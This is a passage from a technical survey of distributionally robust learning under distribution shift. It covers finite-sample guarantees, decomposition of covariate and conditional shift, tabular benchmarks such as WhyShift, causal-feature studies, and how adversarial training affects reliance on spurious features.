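The test on real data used a Perturb-seq experiment on RPE1 cells, a human cell line. Perturb-seq suppresses ("knocks down") one gene at a time and measures the expression of many genes in each cell. The task was to predict the expression of the gene EIF1 from that of nine others. The training set had 11,485 untreated cells and 1,865 cells from ten knockdown environments, one for each of these ten genes. The test set had 50 environments in which the experimenters had knocked down some other gene.

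With several environments, the CvM penalty can be computed within each and averaged. Yang and colleagues also added it to the DRIG objective. The two parts cover different shifts because DRIG's disturbances, unlike the reweightings, can change P(Y|X). With all the training data, the combination had the lowest median error (0.317) and worst-case error (0.681) of the six methods compared.

They then varied the number of knockdown environments available in training, using about 5,000 cells each time. The table gives the squared error in the worst test environment, averaged over 20 random draws.

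| Knockdown environments | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | CvM | DRIG + CvM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

The CvM penalty performs nearly as well with untreated cells alone as with all ten knockdowns. DRIG performs much worse with the fewest environments but outperforms the CvM penalty once five are available. This fits the theory, in which DRIG learns its directions from differences between environments, while the CvM penalty does not need those differences.

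These figures are optimistic for every method with a setting to tune, because the researchers chose each setting by its error on the test environments. With no knockdown data, the chosen λ was the largest one tried in every draw, so the best value is uncertain. The comparison also puts least squares at a disadvantage because, following Shen and colleagues, the 50 test environments were the ones where least squares fitted to untreated cells had done worst. Nobody knows the true causal coefficients for EIF1, so the lower errors are evidence of better prediction under these knockdowns but don't directly show whether the method found the causes.

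## What finite data can guarantee

An ambiguity set protects a model only if the worst case computed from a sample is close to the true worst case over the set, and the distribution the model is later used on lies in or near the set. More data from the same source helps only with the first condition.

The first condition is harder to meet when the adversary can concentrate on a small group. Suppose about 50 of 1,000 training examples have Y = +1 and S = −1, and the C-follower's error is 20% both overall and in that group. The estimate of its overall error has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, but the estimate for the group has a standard error of 5.7 points. Group DRO therefore relies on much noisier estimates than ERM does.

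### How large a Wasserstein ball must be

A common way to choose the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the distribution that generated the data, with high probability. As Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, the radius then has to be of order

$$n^{-1/\max(2,d)},$$

where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. Samples leave large gaps in high-dimensional spaces, so the empirical distribution stays far from the true one.

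Later results achieve faster rates under weaker requirements. A radius of order n^(−1/2) is enough for linear models, or when the ball only has to contain some distribution with the same best parameters as the true one. Analysts can also avoid the dimension problem by measuring the complexity of the losses instead of the distance between distributions.

Most of these guarantees concern only sampling error. An analyst who expects a real shift needs a radius that stays large as the sample grows, and the sample size doesn't determine how large.

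### When every training input is distinct

Causal-transport DRO has a further estimation problem. If no input occurs twice in the sample, the input alone identifies the outcome, so the restriction on the adversary has no effect and the causal-transport ball is the same set as the ordinary Wasserstein ball.

With continuous inputs this happens at every sample size, so collecting more data doesn't help. Consider the earlier linear predictor with noise variance 1, a coefficient of 0.5 on S and a movement budget of v = 0.25. The true worst-case risk is 1.0625 if the adversary sees only the inputs and 1.5625 if it also sees the labels. When the inputs are all distinct, the causal method's estimate converges to 1.5625, although the method is meant to estimate the risk from an adversary that sees only the inputs.

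The two-feature example avoids the problem because its inputs take only four values, each with many outcomes. If every row also had a unique record number as an input, the adversary could look up each label from that number and flip S exactly where S is right. This would remove the causal restriction, even though no sensible model would use the record number.

### Restoring the restriction

The simplest remedy is to have data with repeated inputs. Zhang and Wang write their empirical distribution this way, with M distinct inputs and several recorded outcomes for each. This form suits a shop that has faced the same conditions many times.

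Otherwise the analyst has to pool outcomes from similar inputs. One method divides the input space into cells and moves every input to the centre of its cell. In the theory of adapted transport, which respects the order in which information arrives, the result is an adapted empirical measure. If P(Y|X) changes smoothly and the outcome is a single number, a rough calculation for cells of width w in d dimensions gives

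$$\text{error}\ \approx\ w+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,w^{d}}}.$$

The first error term comes from treating different inputs in a cell as the same, and the second from having only about n·wᵈ outcomes per cell. The best cell width is of order n^(−1/(d+2)), and the error shrinks at the same rate. With ten input dimensions, halving the error takes about 4,096 times as much data.

If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the cells are 0.1 wide, two features give 100 cells, and 10,000 examples put about 100 outcomes in each. Ten features give ten billion cells, so unless the data cluster, almost every occupied cell has only one example and the restriction again rules nothing out.

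Smoothing has a similar drawback. The analyst can give each input the outcomes of its neighbours, with more weight on nearer ones, and the width of the neighbourhood plays the role of w. This smoothing has to happen before the adversary moves anything, so the entropy term in Zhang and Wang's method, which applies later, can't replace it. They prove that their training algorithm reaches an approximate stationary point, with tolerance ε, using on the order of ε⁻⁵ random draws. That guarantee covers solving the optimisation problem but not how well the sample represents the population.

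A parametric model can avoid the loss of accuracy caused by high dimension. If the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise with the same distribution at every input, the analyst can pool all n residuals to estimate that distribution. The estimate's accuracy then depends on whether these assumptions hold.

### A dimension-free radius from structural equations

Ehyaei and colleagues claim that the radius of their structural causal ambiguity set can shrink at a rate whose order doesn't depend on the dimension. They rely on their method's usual assumptions of additive noise, invertible equations and no hidden common causes, which let the analyst recover independent noise terms. They also assume that the transport cost splits into separate costs for those terms.

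Such a rate is plausible because the noise terms are independent. Their joint distribution is the product of their individual distributions, so the analyst can estimate each one separately. For a one-dimensional term, the Wasserstein error from n samples is usually of order 1/√n. If there are k such terms and the transport cost is summed over them, the total error is at most of order k/√n. The dimension k therefore affects the size of this bound but not how quickly it shrinks as n grows.

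If the two-feature example had twenty features, each caused only by the label and with independent noise, the analyst would need to estimate 21 proportions, one for the label and one for each feature's chance of matching it. Without that causal structure, the analyst would need to estimate a probability for each of about 2.1 million combinations of label and features.

Avoiding the curse of dimensionality depends on knowing the structural equations. Ehyaei and colleagues show that their method still converges to the right answer when the analyst has to estimate them, but convergence can be slow. If a variable has ten direct causes and the form of the relationship is unknown, estimating it is a ten-dimensional regression problem, so convergence again slows with dimension. A hidden common cause would also make the noise terms dependent, so the product of their separate distributions would not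 be their true joint distribution.

### Bounds on loss after a shift

Li and colleagues study the loss on a given target distribution, which is what a user of the model cares about. Most earlier theory covered either the loss on the source distribution or the worst-case loss over the ambiguity set. They assume that the data and the loss are bounded, and that moving a data point by one unit changes its loss by at most L.

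Let D be the 1-Wasserstein distance between source and target, and let J be the lowest expected loss that any available decision achieves on the source. Their bound for ERM, rearranged, is

$$\text{target loss}\ \le\ J+L\,D+\text{sampling error}.$$

For DRO with radius r it is

$$\text{target loss}\ \le\ J+L\,(D-r)_+ +\Lambda_r+\text{sampling error}.$$

Λ_r is the amount by which an adversary with radius r can raise the loss of the best source decision. The sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2) in both cases, although its size may depend on the dimension.

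A larger radius leaves less of the shift uncovered but raises the penalty Λ_r. The adversary can't raise the loss by more than L per unit of movement, so Λ_r is at most L·r. So for r up to D, the shift terms in the DRO bound are never larger than those in the ERM bound, and they are smaller if the best source decision is less sensitive than L allows. Once r reaches D, the ball contains the target, so increasing the radius further can only loosen the bound.

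A smaller upper bound on the loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. Li and colleagues give an example in which the decision x lies between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z always equals 1 in the source. For any radius below 1, DRO chooses x = 1, as ERM does, so it can't do better than ERM on any target.

Robust satisficing is an alternative to DRO that sets an acceptable loss τ, then picks the decision whose expected loss rises above τ most slowly as the distribution moves away from the training data. If τ allows an extra source loss of 0.5, this method chooses x = 0.5 in the example. When z moves up to 1.5, its loss is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for ERM. When z moves down to 0.5, its loss is 0.75, while ERM's is still 0.5. The two shifts are the same size, so which method has the lower loss depends only on the direction of the shift.

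Direction matters just as much in the two-feature example. Let each flip of C, S or Y count as a distance of 1, so that D = 0.8 and L = 1 for both classifiers. Adding L·D to each classifier's training error bounds its test error at 90% for the S-follower and 100% for the C-follower. The S-follower's test error is exactly 90%, but the C-follower's stays at 20%, so the bounds rank the two classifiers in the wrong order. An analyst who knows that only S will change can set L = 0 for the C-follower, which lowers its bound to 20%.

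### What the newsvendor simulations found

Li and colleagues tested DRO and robust satisficing on a simulated shop with limited capacity that orders two products. Average demand was 50 for each product in the training distribution. Each unsold unit cost 1, and each unit of unmet demand cost 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2.

In the first test, the methods received the size of the shift but not its direction, and each size was tested with 500 random directions. DRO generally had lower costs than robust satisficing, which did worse overall than ERM. DRO's advantage over ERM was uneven because a larger radius led DRO to order more of product 2, which helped a lot when demand for product 2 rose but could hurt when demand for product 1 rose.

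The second test gave the methods the correct direction of the shift but a size between one third and four times the true value. When demand rose mainly for product 2 and the stated size was much too small, DRO and robust satisficing could both beat ERM, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. DRO did better than robust satisficing when the stated size was too large. When demand rose mainly for product 1, overstating the shift made DRO worse than ERM.

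These results depend on a restricted ambiguity set, in which the adversary could change only the average of a normal distribution. An unrestricted 1-Wasserstein ball gives the same orders as ERM for this kind of loss. An extra unit of unmet demand costs the same however much the shop has ordered, so the adversary adds the same penalty to every order and doesn't change which one is best.

Results also depended on costs in a second application, where ten stores could share stock. When ordering in advance was cheap and the stated shift was too large, DRO ordered far too much and did worse than both alternatives. When ordering cost more, DRO was more cautious and could beat robust satisficing.

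### Measuring covariate and conditional shift separately

A single distance D mixes changes in the inputs with changes in how outcomes depend on them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) derives a bound with a separate term for each. But the conditional shift at a given input has no clear meaning if one of the two distributions never produces that input. If all the training cows stand on grass, the training data don't define the chance that a cow on a beach has the label "cow".

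Their solution is to compare nearby inputs instead of identical ones. They first find the coupling γ* of source and target inputs that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\text{distance}(x_S,x_T)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\gamma\,\|\,P_X^S\otimes P_X^T\big).$$

The second term is an entropy penalty, which favours spreading each input over several partners. With β above zero there is exactly one best coupling. The minimum is their measure of covariate shift, A. Their measure of conditional shift, B, is the average Wasserstein distance between the outcome distributions of matched inputs:

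$$B=\mathbb{E}_{(x_S,x_T)\sim\gamma^*}\big[W_1\big(P^S_{Y|x_S},\,P^T_{Y|x_T}\big)\big].$$

The bound is then

$$\text{target loss}\ \le\ \text{source loss}+L_f L_1 A+L_2 B,$$

where L_f is the model's sensitivity to its inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are the loss's sensitivity to the prediction and the label. The inputs can be raw data or the features that a network has learned, and this choice matters a great deal. The table applies the bound to the two-feature example, with labels coded 0 and 1, flips that cost 1 and β close to zero.

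| Inputs and classifier | Training error | Covariate shift A | Conditional shift B | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only, predicts C | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| S only, predicts S | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C and S, predicts S | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 0.90 |

The bound is exact when the representation contains a single feature, and it shows that the conditional shift in S is the problem. When the representation contains both features, the bound exceeds 1, so it is useless. The conditional term would also be the same for a classifier that followed C, because B depends on the representation, not the classifier built on it.

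Estimating A is difficult in high dimensions, where two samples from the same distribution can look far apart. Chen and Xia split each sample in half, measure the distance between halves of the same sample, and use it to correct the distance between source and target. They estimate B by averaging the distance between the labels of matched examples, which gives too high an estimate if labels are noisy. Even with no shift, two training samples from the two-feature example would give an estimate of about 0.15, because people with identical inputs often have different labels.

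The convergence proof for A sets β to zero, while the proof for B requires β above zero, so no single value of β has both guarantees. The chance of a large error falls exponentially with the sample size only after that size passes a threshold, which may grow quickly with the dimension.

In a regression task on enzyme stability, Chen and Xia trained a small network on 60 enzyme families and tested it on 120 others. The estimated bound was slightly above the actual error overall, and conditional shift contributed heavily. On Colored MNIST, the bound tracked the test error well. On PACS, a set of images in different visual styles, the bound was much looser but still followed the trend in test error within each run.

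The method needs labelled target data to estimate B. An analyst with those labels could measure the target error directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

### How quickly conditional group DRO converges

Conditional group DRO needs only unlabelled target data, because its adversary mixes the labelling rules of the sources. Guo and colleagues ask how far the parameters estimated from a sample, θ̂, are from the parameters θ* that the method would choose with unlimited data. A standard argument gives only a slow rate:

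$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|\ \lesssim\ (d/n)^{1/4},$$

where n is the size of the smallest source sample. Halving the error could take 16 times as much data. The rate is slow because the adversary's objective is linear in the source weights. Several mixtures can be equally bad for the model, and a small sampling error may then cause a large change in the adversary's choice.

Guo and colleagues improve the rate to √(d/n), which means that halving the error takes four times as much data. Their proof replaces the curved part of the loss with a quadratic approximation around θ̂. On the sample, the approximate problem has the same solution as the original. In the population, the two solutions differ by at most the order of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖², which is small enough because the slow rate is squared. The curvature of the approximate problem also makes the adversary's problem better behaved, which simplifies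 the analysis.

The result requires n to be much larger than d³ and the unlabelled target sample to be larger still. Every source must also cover the target's inputs. The method has to estimate each source's labelling rule and how common each target input is in that source. Only the product of the two errors has to be smaller than n^(−1/2), so both estimates can converge fairly slowly.

Ordinary confidence intervals may still fail because θ̂ may not follow a normal distribution, even in large samples. This can happen when the sources are nearly identical, which makes their weights unstable, or when one source dominates, which puts the weights at the edge of their permitted range. Guo and colleagues instead construct intervals from many perturbed versions of the problem. These intervals cover θ*, which is not necessarily the best choice for the target.

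### When the model fits every training example

Theories of this kind assume that training losses contain information about which groups the model performs poorly on. That information disappears once a large neural network fits every training example, which is why group DRO needed strong regularisation or early stopping.

Linear regression with more parameters than examples shows the problem exactly. Let X be the matrix of training inputs, y the vector of outcomes and W a diagonal matrix of positive example weights. Minimising the weighted squared error plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² gives

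$$\hat\theta=X^\top\big(XX^\top+\lambda W^{-1}\big)^{-1}y,$$

if the training inputs are linearly independent. The weights appear only where λ multiplies them. As λ goes to zero they drop out, and every weighting leads to the same model, the smallest one that fits the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero without any penalty ends there too, even if the weights change during training.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers a broad family of reweighting methods, including group DRO, applied to linear models and very wide neural networks. It proves that in classification, under suitable conditions, weighted training and ERM approach the same maximum-margin classifier.

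Suppose the network can memorise individual examples but tends towards solutions that require less memorising. With 1,000 examples from the two-feature distribution, it has to memorise about 100 exceptions if it follows S and about 200 if it follows C, so it tends to follow S. Giving the exceptions more weight doesn't change how many there are, but discarding data does. If the analyst keeps 50 examples from each combination of Y and S, following S requires memorising 100 exceptions and following C only 40.

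Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, 2020) found that making networks larger could raise the error on minority groups, even when training gave those groups more weight. Discarding majority examples worked better than this reweighting.

### Regularisation, retraining and data allocation

The regression formula also shows why regularisation has to be strong for reweighting to have much effect. If the training inputs are perpendicular and of length 1, the fitted value for an example with weight w is w/(w + λ) times its outcome. With λ = 0.01, the fitted value is 99.0% of the outcome for an example with weight 1 and 99.9% for one with weight 10, so the weights hardly matter. With λ = 1, the figures are 50% and 91%, but the model no longer fits the data closely, which can lower its average accuracy.

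Last-layer retraining is an alternative that takes less compute. The analyst keeps the features that the network has learned and fits a new final classifier on held-out data, often with equal numbers from each group. The network hasn't memorised those examples, so mistakes on them are informative again. This can work only if the network has learned the core feature alongside the spurious one.

Resampling and last-layer retraining usually aim for equal groups, but the analyst may not need equality. In the two-feature example, the best classifier predicts C as long as the rate at which S matches the label is between 20% and 80%. If S conflicts with the label in 100 of 1,000 examples, the analyst would need to collect 800 more conflicting examples to balance the data, but only 126 to bring the match rate below 80%. A careful analyst would collect more than 126 to allow for sampling error.

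Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this question more generally in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. In their model, the core and spurious attributes each produce normally distributed features. They calculate the best linear classifier for a given mix of training groups, then its average accuracy across the groups. For one level of difficulty, they tried about 118,000 mixes (49³). Equal groups gave an accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes, including some that were far from equal, scored above 91.8%.

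The same calculation gives the change in group shares that would raise average accuracy fastest from a given starting point. This change often does not bring the shares closer to equal. Pan and colleagues report that making it helped from some starting points in experiments on images and text. They also use it to set the group shares for resampling and last-layer retraining.

Average accuracy can hide a larger loss for one group, though. In their model, a classifier that weights the spurious feature a tenth as much as the core one has an average accuracy of 91.8%, 0.3 points below the balanced result. Its accuracy is 93.9% where the spurious attribute agrees with the label and 89.7% where it doesn't, so the worst-off groups lose 2.4 points.

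## Which shifts occur in real data and which methods help

Whether covariate-only DRO gives enough protection depends on how often P(Y|X) changes in practice. Finding out requires a way to separate the part of a performance drop caused by covariate shift from the part caused by conditional shift.

### Dividing a drop in performance

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose such a method, called DISDE. It compares outcomes on a "shared" distribution of inputs, which covers only inputs that both the training distribution P and the target distribution Q produce. One choice has a density proportional to

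$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is high only where both densities are high. Let R_P(x) be a model's average loss at input x when outcomes follow P, and R_Q(x) its average loss when they follow Q. The total change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[R_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[R_Q]\big).$$

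The middle term keeps the inputs the same and changes the outcomes, so it measures conditional shift. The other two measure covariate shift. The first is large if hard inputs seen in training have become more common, and the last is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. To estimate the terms, the analyst trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and uses its probabilities to reweight both samples. This requires labelled data from the target.

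In the two-feature example, C and S agree half the time under the shared distribution. The table shows how each classifier's error changes, in percentage points, from training to test.

| | S-follower | C-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Covariate shift, first term | +6.7 | +16.0 |
| Conditional shift | +66.5 | 0 |
| Covariate shift, last term | +6.7 | −16.0 |
| Test error | 90.0 | 20.0 |

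Conditional shift accounts for 83% of the S-follower's loss. The C-follower's conditional term is zero, although P(Y|X) changed just as much, because the model's error rises by 67 points where the features agree and falls by 67 points where they disagree, and the two changes cancel out. The result therefore depends on the model, and a small conditional term doesn't prove that P(Y|X) stayed the same.

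### Conditional shift in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to American census records and to traffic data. Their collection of tasks is called WhyShift. For each pair of training and target data, they took the best version of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and divided its drop in accuracy. They selected seven pairs to cover a range of shifts:

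| Task | Training → target | Accuracy drop (points) | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
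| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column shows how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across many models. The researchers created the last shift by resampling Californians by age, because natural covariate shifts were hard to find.

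Across the larger collection, the paper reports that conditional shift caused more than half of the accuracy loss in 87% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The introduction gives 80% instead, and 169 appears both as the number of possible pairs and as the number with large drops, so the exact share is uncertain. Many pairs also share a source state, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Still, conditional shift was clearly common in these datasets.

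Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main reason. Let V be a variable that nobody recorded. Then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_v P(y\mid x,v)\,P(v\mid x),$$

so P(Y|X) changes whenever V becomes more or less common among people with the same recorded features, even if V's own relation to the outcome is stable. Photographs and text usually contain most of what determines the label, so the researchers expect strong conditional shift to be rarer there unless the labels are noisy.

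The income task shows the effect of a missing variable. A shallow decision tree, fitted to predict where the California and Puerto Rico models disagreed, picked out college-educated people in jobs such as management and teaching. Such jobs depend on communication, and Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 points. In terms of the formula above, recording V turned much of a conditional shift into a covariate shift. The same feature made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota, so deciding whether to collect it requires knowing where the model will be used.

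Targeted data collection also improved accuracy in Puerto Rico. Adding 250 labelled examples from the group that the tree had identified helped more than adding 250 random examples from Puerto Rico.

### How DRO fared

WhyShift compared 22 methods, testing 200 settings of each on every pair. The methods included joint DRO in its tail-average and χ² forms, versions of both that limit the influence of outliers, and group DRO. These DRO methods were competitive on the Mississippi, New York taxi and age shifts but not on the other four, and their results varied widely with their settings. Tuning them on target data improved their results noticeably.

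The tree-based methods had good target accuracy in six of the seven cases. Their accuracy fell at least as much from source to target as that of other methods, so they probably did well because they fitted the source better. The DRO methods used small neural networks instead of trees, which complicates a direct comparison between DRO and XGBoost.

The study also gives little evidence about group DRO with well-chosen groups, because nobody had shown that the attributes used to define its groups were the spurious ones. The groups were men and women in the census tasks and hours of the day in the traffic tasks. The calculations for the two-feature example show how much the choice of groups matters. An August 2025 revision of the WhyShift study expanded it to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and again found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

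*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports average and worst-subgroup accuracy for models trained in Arizona, Massachusetts or Michigan. The table averages the results over the three states, first for test data from the training state and then for test data from another state.

| Method | Average, same state | Worst subgroup, same state | Average, new state | Worst subgroup, new state |
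|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | 77.9% | 63.7% | 77.2% | 62.6% |
| XGBoost | 79.1% | 66.1% | 78.2% | 64.3% |
| Joint DRO, tail average | 76.1% | 66.4% | 73.6% | 60.9% |
| Joint DRO, χ² | 75.9% | 65.0% | 73.4% | 60.9% |

Joint DRO had higher worst-subgroup accuracy than the ordinary neural network within a state, but lower worst-subgroup accuracy in a new state. The new-state difference is smaller than the reported spread in the ordinary network's results, so it may be noise, but the loss in average accuracy is well outside that spread. Relationships between variables can change in a new state in ways that reweighting the old state's examples does not reproduce.

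### Do causal features transfer better?

If unrestricted sets do badly, a model might do better using only the causes of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* on 16 prediction tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contained several domains, such as different places or populations. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the outcome, trained one set of models on those features and another on all the features, and tested both in a new domain.

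The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, in both the original domain and the new one. The causal models were expected to be less accurate in the original domain because they had less information. More surprisingly, their accuracy fell at least as much as that of the models with all the features when both were applied to the new domain. Training methods designed for causal robustness did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data either failed to run or picked features that worked no better than the researchers' own choices. The results held up when the researchers allowed for mistakes in classifying the features.

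Nastl and Hardt don't think this contradicts the theory. The minimax results in the earlier section on structural causal models assume that the outcome's equation stays fixed and that changes elsewhere can be arbitrarily strong. Neither assumption has to hold between two real populations. Even a correct causal model can lose accuracy under a pure covariate shift if the new inputs are harder to classify, so the size of the drop alone doesn't show whether the equation changed.

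A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), argues that the selected features didn't fit the theory. Several causal features' relation to the outcome changed between domains, while some non-causal features' relation was stable. The advantage of a model with all the features is unsurprising, since it could use those stable signals. The reply criticises the lack of a stability check before feature selection in the original study, and concludes that the results are evidence that the assumptions of causal generalisation do not hold in these datasets.

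That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it doesn't support the practical advice to use causal features. Checking stability requires data from several domains. An analyst with data from only one domain must rely on causal knowledge, and in these 16 tasks that knowledge was a poor guide to which features would be stable.

The two-feature example also shows that a full set of features can beat the causal ones even when dropping a spurious feature would improve it, so the comparison is weak evidence about spurious features. Neither C nor S causes the label, so a classifier restricted to causes can only guess, scoring 50%. The best classifier trained on all the features follows S, and it does better than guessing as long as S matches the label more than half the time. If the match rate falls from 90% to 70% in a new domain, this classifier still beats the causal one by 20 points, but a classifier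 that followed C would have scored 80%.

### When a benchmark cannot reveal reliance on a spurious feature

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the test data in many benchmarks don't contain the shifts that would expose a model's reliance on a spurious feature, so removing the feature doesn't improve a model's score. One warning sign is "accuracy on the line", a strong positive relation between models' accuracy on the training distribution and on the shifted one.

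The two-feature example gives the exact condition. Take a range of classifiers that follow S in a share w of the cases where C and S disagree, and follow C in the rest. If S matches the label at a rate r in the test data,

$$\text{training accuracy}=0.8+0.1\,w,\qquad \text{test accuracy}=0.8+(r-0.8)\,w.$$

Plotted against each other, these accuracies form a straight line with slope 10(r − 0.8).

| How often S matches the label at test | S-follower | C-follower | Slope |
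|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 80% | +0.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | −1 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | −7 |

In the first row, the spurious link has weakened, but the S-follower is still more accurate. A researcher using this benchmark would conclude that removing S does harm, which is true for this shift but false for the stronger ones. Real collections of models also differ in general quality. If every model followed C but some made more random mistakes, training and test accuracy would rise and fall together whatever happened to S, so a positive slope isn't conclusive.

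Tabular benchmarks differ on how closely accuracy after a shift tracks accuracy before it. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which covers 15 classification tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare, found a linear trend between the two. It also found that robustness methods could narrow the gap between them, but lowered accuracy before the shift. In WhyShift, a linear trend fitted well only for the two shifts dominated by covariate change, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.84. For the other five shifts, R² was between 0.04 and 0.51.

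Liu and colleagues also examined five older tabular tasks that researchers had used to test performance across demographic groups. They trained models on the largest group, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. These models did almost as well as models trained on the smallest group, which suggests that P(Y|X) barely differed between the groups. Such tasks are a weak test of a method designed for conditional shift.

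A weak linear trend does not show that a benchmark is suitable either, because a missing variable like English proficiency can disrupt the trend even when no recorded feature is spurious in the sense used here. The benchmark's designers need to know which relationship changed and by how much.

### Matching the constraint to the data

Even a suitable benchmark can be misleading if it contains only one kind of spurious link. Kaur, Kiciman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that no fixed constraint on a model works for every kind of shift, and that the constraint should depend on how each attribute came to be linked to the label.

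Veitch and colleagues' two independence conditions can show why. In the earlier example of helpful votes, quality is the core feature and product type confounds the link between sentiment and votes. Suppose half the reviews also have a photograph, for reasons unrelated to anything else, but selection creates a link between photographs and votes because the dataset mostly keeps reviews in which having a photograph goes with being voted helpful.

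As before, quality is independent of sentiment overall, but not among reviews with the same label. Quality and photographs are related overall, because both are associated with votes in the selected data, but they are independent given the label. Requiring predictions to be independent of both attributes overall, or of both given the label, would reject a model that uses only quality. The right constraint is independence from sentiment overall and from photographs given the label. If a dataset had only one of these attributes, one fixed constraint would look sufficient.

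### What perturbing the inputs does

Adversarial training is the most common way to let an adversary change inputs while keeping their labels. At each step, the algorithm moves every training input a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the model on the moved inputs. The adversary sees the labels and can usually move all the features. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training can make models more dependent on spurious features, although many researchers had expected it to reduce that dependence.

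Their theory concerns linear regression with normally distributed inputs. The outcome depends only on the core features, and the spurious ones add nothing once the core ones are known, so ERM with unlimited data ignores them. Let θ be the model's weights, σ² its ordinary squared error and ε the distance that each input may move. The loss under perturbation is

$$\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2,$$

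where the norm of θ depends on how the limit on movement is measured. An ℓ₂ limit applies to the straight-line distance and penalises the square root of the sum of squared weights. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each feature separately and penalises the sum of the absolute weights.

The ℓ₂ penalty favours spreading weight over correlated features. Two nearly identical features with weights of 0.5 make about the same prediction as one feature with a weight of 1, but the penalty is 0.71 instead of 1. Suppose that a core and a spurious feature both have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The best weights are those of ridge regression with some penalty λ, and the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight is

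$$\frac{\rho\lambda}{1-\rho^2+\lambda}.$$

The ratio is zero without a perturbation and positive with any nonzero penalty. For ρ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, it is 0.47. The adversary makes the model rely on the spurious feature, which it did not do under ERM.

The ℓ∞ penalty is 1 for both ways of dividing the weight, so spreading it has no such advantage. In the same example, the spurious feature gets no weight if the two features have the same scale. If the spurious feature is k times larger, a smaller weight on it has the same effect on the prediction, and the model gives it weight once kρ exceeds 1. For ρ = 0.8, that happens when its scale is more than 1.25 times the core feature's. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features.

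This is consistent with the earlier result that a transport adversary can make a linear model drop S, because that adversary could move only S. When the adversary can also move C, the model can use S to avoid depending too heavily on C.

### Evidence from image models

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 image classifiers trained with perturbations, using two network sizes, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ limits, and five values of ε. One test replaced each image's background with one from either the same class or a random class. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy more in nine of the ten ℓ₂ models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models than in an ordinary network. The larger network trained with the highest ℓ₂ limit lost 18.9% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

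Only the last layer of each network was retrained on Waterbirds. The accuracy gap between birds on their usual backgrounds and birds on unusual ones was larger than normal for all ten ℓ₂ models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models.

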